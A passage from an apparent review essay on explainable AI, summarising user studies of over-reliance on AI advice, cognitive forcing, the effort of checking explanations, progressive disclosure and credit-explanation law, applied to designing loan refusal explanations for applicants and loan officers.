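In the second experiment, people made the right decision 46 percent of the time without the AI, 68 percent with its recommendations alone, and 74 percent when they also had explanations. But someone who copied every recommendation would have been right about 75 percent of the time, so the improvement doesn't show that the explanations helped people judge the AI.

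### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

This problem affects many studies. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will improve their decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people tried to spot fake reviews. They were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent of the time with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

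Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Each group had about 100 people.

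For beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88 percent. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. The explanations seem to have made the AI's answers more convincing whether or not they were right. On the book reviews, however, people did better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants may have learned to rely on it less.

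The researchers also tried showing people arguments against the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Making a loan officer doubt the model helps only if the officer can then work out the right answer.

Explanations that people liked better didn't lead to better decisions either. One of the researchers picked out the most telling phrases in each review by hand. Among participants judging beer reviews, 53 percent found these explanations useful, compared with 38 percent for the AI's own.

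Later results are similar. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations let people finish faster, but did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. In the apartment study and the loan study by He and colleagues, people were also worse at resisting a model's mistakes when they had more information about it.

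Satisfaction and accuracy can also rise together. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 and politics were misinformation. A language model wrote two kinds of explanation, one about a claim's wording and the other about its social context, such as who was sharing it. In the first experiment, people who saw two explanations that agreed were more accurate, and had a better experience, than people who saw only one kind. When the explanations conflicted, people were no more accurate than those who saw no explanation. Some looked for more evidence, but others relied on what they already believed.

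These explanations may have helped because they gave people information about the claim itself. Similarly, a loan officer would learn more from a bank record confirming missed payments than from a clearer chart of how many points the model deducted for those payments.

### Making people think first

Designers who can't rely on people to study an explanation can try to make them study it. Psychologists call measures that do this *cognitive forcing functions*. Doctors, for example, use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements before they become diagnoses.

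Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. In a quarter of cases, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

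Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. This is what people did about the ingredient to remove when the AI had picked the wrong one:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
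| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, making people think first more than tripled the share who chose correctly, but they still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's suggestion. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people with AI help did about equally well whether or not they were made to think first.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The detailed results are weaker. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust and in how much they wanted to use the system were not statistically significant. The correlations are better evidence, as people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. This doesn't show that disliking a system makes anyone more careful,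 since people who trust an AI will naturally follow it more often.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing improved high and low scorers' ability to identify the right ingredient by similar amounts. But only high scorers got significantly better at the full task, which included finding the best replacement. An interface that makes loan officers think harder may therefore be most helpful to those who already enjoy mental effort.

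*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested deliberately incomplete explanations in two newer experiments, with 264 and 210 people. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They were given a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance. They gave people less to read but left them some of the reasoning to do, so a short explanation can be useful because it takes effort. This works only if people know something is missing and can supply it themselves, which an applicant whose letter lists two reasons usually can't.

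### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will sensibly skip it. The researchers dispute the idea that people follow AI systems because they are lazy or biased by nature.

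The lender's officer can illustrate this. Suppose the model is wrong about one applicant in five, and that each wrong decision later costs the officer ten minutes of extra work. Following the model every time costs an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes per applicant. The officer gains by checking only if:

*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Here *c* is the time a check takes, *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, *q* is the share of its mistakes that the check would catch, and *L* is the cost of a wrong decision. These are some invented cases:

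| What the officer has | Time to check (*c*) | Mistakes caught (*q*) | Average time saved (*p* × *q* × *L*) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the applicant's file | 6 minutes | All | 2 minutes | No |
| A long explanation | 4 minutes | All | 2 minutes | No |
| An explanation that makes mistakes obvious | 1 minute | All | 2 minutes | Yes |
| A very short explanation | 30 seconds | One in five | 24 seconds | No |

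The long explanation cuts the work of checking by a third, but the officer still has no reason to use it, so an experiment would find that it made no difference. The very short explanation is the quickest to read, but it fails because it reveals so few mistakes. Simplicity helps a loan officer when it makes checking easier, and cutting lines that would have exposed an error makes checking harder.

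The officer also has to guess how often the model is wrong. If a fluent or familiar explanation persuades them that it errs only once in 20 cases, the expected saving from a check falls to 30 seconds, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still lead people to check less. If the model really does improve, to one mistake in 100, a check that takes more than six seconds isn't worthwhile, and the few remaining mistakes will probably get through.

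Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted. They had expected it to reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, but saw no noticeable reduction. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and high, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong answers. These mazes were hard to solve alone, but checking whether the route crossed a wall was much easier.

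Another experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". People had to trace these through the maze themselves, and they followed the AI's mistakes about as often as people with no explanation. The directions described the same route, so the highlighting helped because it made the route easier to check. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong answer.

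The researchers also varied the reward for correct answers. In the largest mazes, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. At the lender, the officer has less at stake than the applicant. The officer may not think a careful check is worth ten minutes of extra work, but a wrongly refused applicant might lose a home. The lender could encourage careful checks by rewarding accuracy or allowing more time for each case.

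Finally, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. So people valued an explanation more when it saved them more work. Their preferences largely matched what helped them, unlike in the experiment with ingredient lists. People in that experiment said which explanation they preferred rather than paying for it, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

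The theory explains the maze results well, but it is harder to test elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study failed because the reviews were too easy to judge and the arguments about the law questions were too hard to follow. That is possible, but the theory can explain almost any failure this way afterwards. A stronger test would measure how much effort a task and its explanation require before predicting the result.

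A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because the highlighted route is itself the evidence for the answer and anyone can see whether it is valid. A feature attribution such as the lender's table shows how the model arrived at 30, but an officer could verify every number and still not know whether the applicant would repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves note that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily tell people whether a prediction is true. The table does make it easy to check the inputs. If it shows 14 points off for missed payments and the bank's records show none, the officer has found a mistake in less than a minute.

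### What the reviews have found

Most papers about explanations don't test them on people. Ashley Suh and others searched for papers on explainable AI and reported in 2025 that only 128 of about 18,000, or 0.7 percent, described a study with people. Nauta and colleagues found a much higher share, 22 percent, because they counted only papers that introduced a new explanation method at selected conferences. A keyword search as broad as Suh's also picks up many papers that merely mention explainability, and it can miss studies that use unexpected terms.

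Yao Rong and others surveyed 97 of the existing studies and found that they disagree. A comprehensive synthesis of user studies was still lacking in July 2025, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*.

The best summary so far of how explanations affect decisions is a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, participants sorted cases into categories, such as whether a borrower would default, and researchers measured how often the participants were right.

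People who had an AI's advice and explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. This means a random person with this help would outscore a random person without it about 64 percent of the time. But most of that benefit came from the advice. When Haag compared people who had advice and explanations with people who had advice alone, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. A random person with both would outscore a random person with only advice about 53 percent of the time.

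Even that may be too generous. Haag rated each study for its risk of bias, looking at matters such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they had published a plan in advance. These are the extra gains from explanations:

| Risk of bias | Gain over advice alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The weakest studies reported the largest benefits. Without them, the overall gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

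No form of explanation clearly did better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task, which would agree with the maze experiments. The meta-analysis didn't test that idea, and an average near zero could result from explanations that help in some tasks and do harm in others.

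Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, so these results don't contradict the evidence that explanations can improve understanding. The results are mainly relevant to the loan officer. None of these studies measured the benefit to an applicant who learns from a counterfactual which debts to clear.

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments to find out how explanations lead to such outcomes. They arranged the research as a chain. An explanation affects what people perceive, such as how well they think they understand. Those perceptions affect what people do, such as following advice, and what they do affects the results. A study that measures only perceptions can report a success even though the decisions get worse. Reinhard and colleagues also call for research on long-term effects. A loan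 officer who sees the same table every day for a year might learn to spot the model's mistakes or might stop reading the table, and a 20-minute experiment can't show which.

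## How can the three criteria be combined, and for which users?

A lender could show a short, simple explanation first, then offer more detail and controls to people who want them. Designers call this *progressive disclosure*, and it began as a way to make software easier to learn. In 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers hid the advanced functions of a word processor from beginners, who then learned faster and made fewer errors.

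### Short first, more on request

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) arrived at this idea by watching people use the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative their writing was. Its model was a weighted sum of 600 words, and its ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. One version showed only a gauge that moved as people typed. The other also coloured individual words to show how they affected the rating.

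In the first study, 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred it and half preferred the plain gauge. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although the two versions scored about the same on a workload questionnaire. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge said it took their whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which looked at words one at a time. With the colours, people could also see mistakes that weren't visible with the gauge alone. One person couldn't accept that the E-meter had marked "isolated", which expressed their most negative thought, as unimportant.

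In the second study, 12 students thought aloud as they wrote. Half saw the coloured words while typing, and the others saw them only after clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some students wanted to see just the few words that mattered most. Several were puzzled that the model treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research has linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. One student was disappointed to learn that clicking the button again wouldn't show more, and wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

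Springer and Whittaker designed a sequence for people like this student. The first click would show a sentence about the method, the second the most influential words, and later clicks the other words and how the researchers had collected the data. For a medical risk model, they would put a what-if tool last, because someone who keeps asking for more is probably willing to spend time using it. They didn't test either sequence.

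A newer experiment gives the idea only modest support. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) showed 32 people summary and detailed descriptions of the data used to train AI systems, each with and without progressive disclosure. People found the detailed descriptions more work, but preferred them and felt they understood the systems better. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce the effort, though it made people feel they had learned more.

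In a second paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt report that even the detailed descriptions scored only 3.5 out of 7 for mental effort. There may therefore have been little effort to save. They also noticed that participants read some parts and skipped others, and they worry that participants overestimated their understanding. The study's only objective measure was how accurately participants criticised the systems, which the researchers consider a weak test of understanding.

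### People who never open the second layer

Many readers will stop at the first screen. In Springer's *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), just half of the students in the think-aloud study who saw only the E-meter's gauge understood how it worked. One suspected that it was responding to their tone of voice or moving at random. In a second study, of 41 people, some of those who saw only the gauge thought it was measuring how fast they typed. In a third, the E-meter briefly showed 53 people the coloured words at three points while they wrote, and 52 of them understood that it was rating individual words.

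People who saw only the gauge judged it mainly by whether its rating matched their own view. Coloured words made people think the E-meter was more accurate if its rating had surprised them, but less accurate if they had expected it. People also spent longer looking at the coloured words after a surprising rating. In a 2020 article on this research, Springer and Whittaker add that people were more likely to consult the details while they were still learning how the system worked.

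This is a problem when a lender's first screen gives debt and missed payments as the reasons for a refusal. Those reasons are familiar, so the applicant immediately thinks they understand the decision and has little reason to click for more. Springer and Whittaker see some benefit in hiding possible errors at first, because people can then form a rough idea of the system without distraction. That may be reasonable for a mood meter, but a loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments needs to find out about the mistake.

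Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants open the full list of reasons and half of those go on to a what-if form, so only 20 see the form. If only the form can show our applicant that clearing missed payments and recent credit applications together would be enough, most people in the same position will never learn it. The most useful fact therefore has to be on the first screen, even if that makes the screen a little longer.

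### One after another or all together

Progressive disclosure also assumes that people cope better with explanations one at a time. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining AI Without Code* with DashAI, software that lets people train models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used three explanations of a model. The first was a curve showing how the prediction changed with a single feature. The second ranked the features by how much worse the model performed when each one's values were shuffled among the cases. The third was a feature attribution from a version of SHAP. Half the participants produced and studied the explanations one at a time, and the other half worked with all three at once.

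The two groups of ten didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations, but a study of this size would usually miss even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. If each person in one group is paired with each person in the other, one group had the higher rating in about 62 of the 100 pairs, according to the test statistic, counting ties as half. Statistical significance would have required about 77. So the result doesn't favour either arrangement or show that they work equally well.

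Satisfaction may also be the wrong thing to measure. The step-by-step chat in Mindlin and colleagues' study improved people's predictions but not their self-reported understanding, so a satisfaction questionnaire could have missed the benefit.

In the DashAI study, novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts, who wanted more detail, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Each arrangement had only five novices and five experts, too few to tell whether the two groups need different arrangements.

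A small study is better at finding places where people get stuck. All 20 participants managed the feature ranking and 18 managed the curve, but only 16 managed the feature attribution. The last result is a useful warning for a lender that plans to send applicants a table of points, although the lender's table is probably simpler than DashAI's chart.

### Should the explanation adapt to the reader?

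Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations should adapt to the user's expertise. Some evidence suggests that people with different backgrounds read the same explanation differently. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots made identical moves as they fetched supplies across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. One gave reasons for each move in ordinary language, another only announced the move, and the third displayed the numbers that had determined it.

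Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more prone to it. Technical training may help someone read a table of points, but it doesn't stop them from trusting it too much. Ehsan and colleagues also describe earlier fieldwork in which business analysts judged whether a model was good by its accuracy score, while data scientists wanted to know which kinds of error lay behind the score.

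It's harder to show that designers should give these groups different amounts of detail. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) reports a survey of 58 people in which knowledge of an app was unrelated to how much detail people wanted in explanations of it. Most preferred a short, moderately detailed text. In Cheng and colleagues' admissions study, education didn't change how much people gained from an interactive display. But these general measures of knowledge didn't capture what a particular reader wanted to find out.

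Labels such as "novice" and "expert" may also be too crude. UX Tigers, a website about interface design, cites the designer Alan Cooper's term "perpetual intermediates" for people who learn enough to do their work and then stop. Judging what a user knows is harder for a lender than for most software companies, because an applicant may read only one or two refusal letters in a lifetime and the lender has no history to go on.

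A language model could rewrite an explanation for each reader. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, after interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They want explanations to answer "Why does this make sense?" in the terms of the reader's own work, and they illustrate this with untested mock-ups. Simpler vocabulary or a translation would clearly help some nurses. But a reason can make medical sense without being the reason for the model's output, and Meske and colleagues accept that keeping such explanations faithful to the model is a problem.

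Even changing the format of an explanation may affect how people judge a system. In a 2024 study of 39 people, Anik and Bunt described the data behind an automated hiring system either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected which aspects of the system people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

A system can also adapt its explanations to the situation instead of the person. In *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025), 44 people judged an AI assistant's suggestions on a simulated smartwatch. One version displayed a four-part explanation every time. An adaptive version displayed it automatically only when the AI's confidence was low, and otherwise hid it behind a button. People were less satisfied with the suggestions when the explanations were adaptive, and 30 of the 44 disliked the extra effort. The adaptive version didn't save time either,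 adding 2.7 seconds to each decision compared with no explanation, while the permanent display added 1.9.

A watch face has little room for an explanation, and opening a list once during a loan application is less annoying than pressing a button for every suggestion. The safest approach for a lender is probably to give all applicants the same reasons and let them choose how much to read and in what language. If the lender guessed each applicant's expertise instead, applicants it underestimated could miss reasons they needed.

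### What the law asks for

The law also limits what a lender can leave out. In the leading European case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached its result. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people must be able to understand which of their personal data were used and how (press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

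The ruling favours explanations that are simple but still sound. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, quotes the court's requirement that the explanation be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" and cover the procedure "actually applied". Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and according to the legal website datenrecht.ch, neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A what-if form provides this kind of information, but a sentence can too, so the ruling doesn't require interactivity. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

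Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that seriously affect someone in certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, unless other EU law already provides the same right. It also covers decisions people make with an AI system's help, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign off on each refusal. Because it requires only the main elements, it favours simplicity over completeness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a lender would need to check the amended timetable.

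American rules are more specific about length. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary sets no limit but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the list of key factors behind a credit score to four, but the number of recent credit enquiries must appear if it was a key factor, even as a fifth.

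Four reasons would be enough for our applicant, because exactly four features lowered the score. Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must also disclose the actual principal reasons even when, as with early repayment, an applicant may not see what they have to do with credit. The American rules therefore put simplicity and soundness ahead of intuitiveness. They don't require explanations to be interactive.

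These rules also allow a kind of progressive disclosure, in which people may never get an explanation unless they ask for one. The European ruling concerns information that people have a right to request, and Regulation B lets a lender send a refusal that only tells applicants they can ask for the reasons within 60 days.

### A layered explanation for the applicant

The lender's page could open with this sentence:

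*Your score was 30 and you needed 50, mainly because of debt and missed payments, but with no missed payments or recent credit applications it would have been 51.*

The sentence separates the main reasons for the refusal from the changes that would have reversed it, because Xuan and colleagues found that people tend to confuse the two. Below it, a button labelled "See all eight things that affected your score" would show that the sentence doesn't cover everything. An American lender that chose to include its reasons in the refusal notice would have to list all the principal ones there. The remaining layers would be the full list, a what-if form and a question box.

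| Layer | Criterion it serves | Cost | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Simplicity | Leaves out five of the eight features | Show it alone, then ask what would have changed the decision and whether anything else counted |
| Full list | Intuitiveness, through a familiar layout | Takes longer to read, and one reason looks wrong | Ask what the score would be without missed payments, and whether early repayment helped or hurt |
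| What-if form | Interactivity | Takes time, and may suggest changes that are impossible in real life | Close the form, then ask people to find a route to a loan for a different applicant |
| Question box | Interactivity | May misunderstand a question and still sound convincing | Enter questions with known answers, then check whether users recognise what it can't tell them |

The full list would start from the base score of 60 and show every addition and subtraction, so that people could check the total. The row for early repayment would read "You repaid a loan early: −9". If the lender's records confirm that lost interest explains the penalty, a note after the row would say so. Some applicants will be annoyed and trust the lender less. To find out whether the note helps, the designer could show it to half of the test users and ask all of them to explain the row in their own words.

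The what-if form would open with the worked example that changes missed payments and recent applications together. It should also link features that change together in real life, such as debt and the savings used to pay it off. The lender would have to warn applicants that the form is based on its current model, which may have changed by the time they have cleared their missed payments.

In the question box, an applicant could ask why the lender had approved their brother. The box would run the model and report exactly what it had done, for example "I set your missed payments to zero and changed nothing else," so users could notice if it had misread their question. It should also tell them when it can't answer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on making explanations informative and given too little attention to stopping people from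 drawing conclusions the explanations don't support. Users could draw such conclusions from the full list too, so it could carry a note that the points may differ for other applicants.

Testing each layer separately wouldn't show whether the layers work together, so the designer could randomly give people the first sentence alone, the layered page, or a single page with everything visible. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the model without looking at the explanation. The comparison should include people who never clicked anything, because those who open every layer are probably more motivated and would make the layered design look better than it is. If people learned as much from the single page in the same time, the lender could do without the layers.

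*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) plans a similar design, with a short explanation that users can expand, for a system that classifies healthcare reviews. The planned evaluation covers users' understanding, trust, mental effort and willingness to rely on the system. Willingness to rely on a system is a poor goal by itself, especially for users whose job is to notice its errors.

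### What the loan officer needs

The applicant's page would suit a loan officer badly. The applicant wants to know what the model did and what to change, while the officer has to judge whether the model is right. A reassuring first sentence could lead the officer to stop checking.

The officer's screen should show the applicant's file first and reveal the score only after the officer enters a provisional decision. Making people decide first reduced but didn't eliminate over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment. The screen should then show all eight rows of points, including those in the applicant's favour, with the evidence beside each. None of this should be behind a button, since officers have little reason to check a score unless checking is quick.

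Professionals may welcome this much detail. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked eight people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings how much explanation they wanted from an AI assistant. Six chose a medium amount, two chose a detailed explanation, and nobody chose a brief one. Eight people's preferences are weak evidence, and they don't show which amount would help people catch the most errors.

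A what-if form would be less useful to the officer in everyday cases, because it shows how the model responds to a change, not whether this applicant will repay. It could be useful in a periodic review of the model. An officer who deleted an early repayment and saw the score rise might question the rule behind it.

Testing the officer's screen requires cases with known answers, but the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could instead use old loans it granted, and plant mistakes in some of the files, such as another customer's missed payments. The designer should count both how often officers follow the model when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right, because a screen that only made them suspicious would make the first error rarer and the second more common. The lender should repeat the test after several months, when officers may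 have stopped reading the screen.
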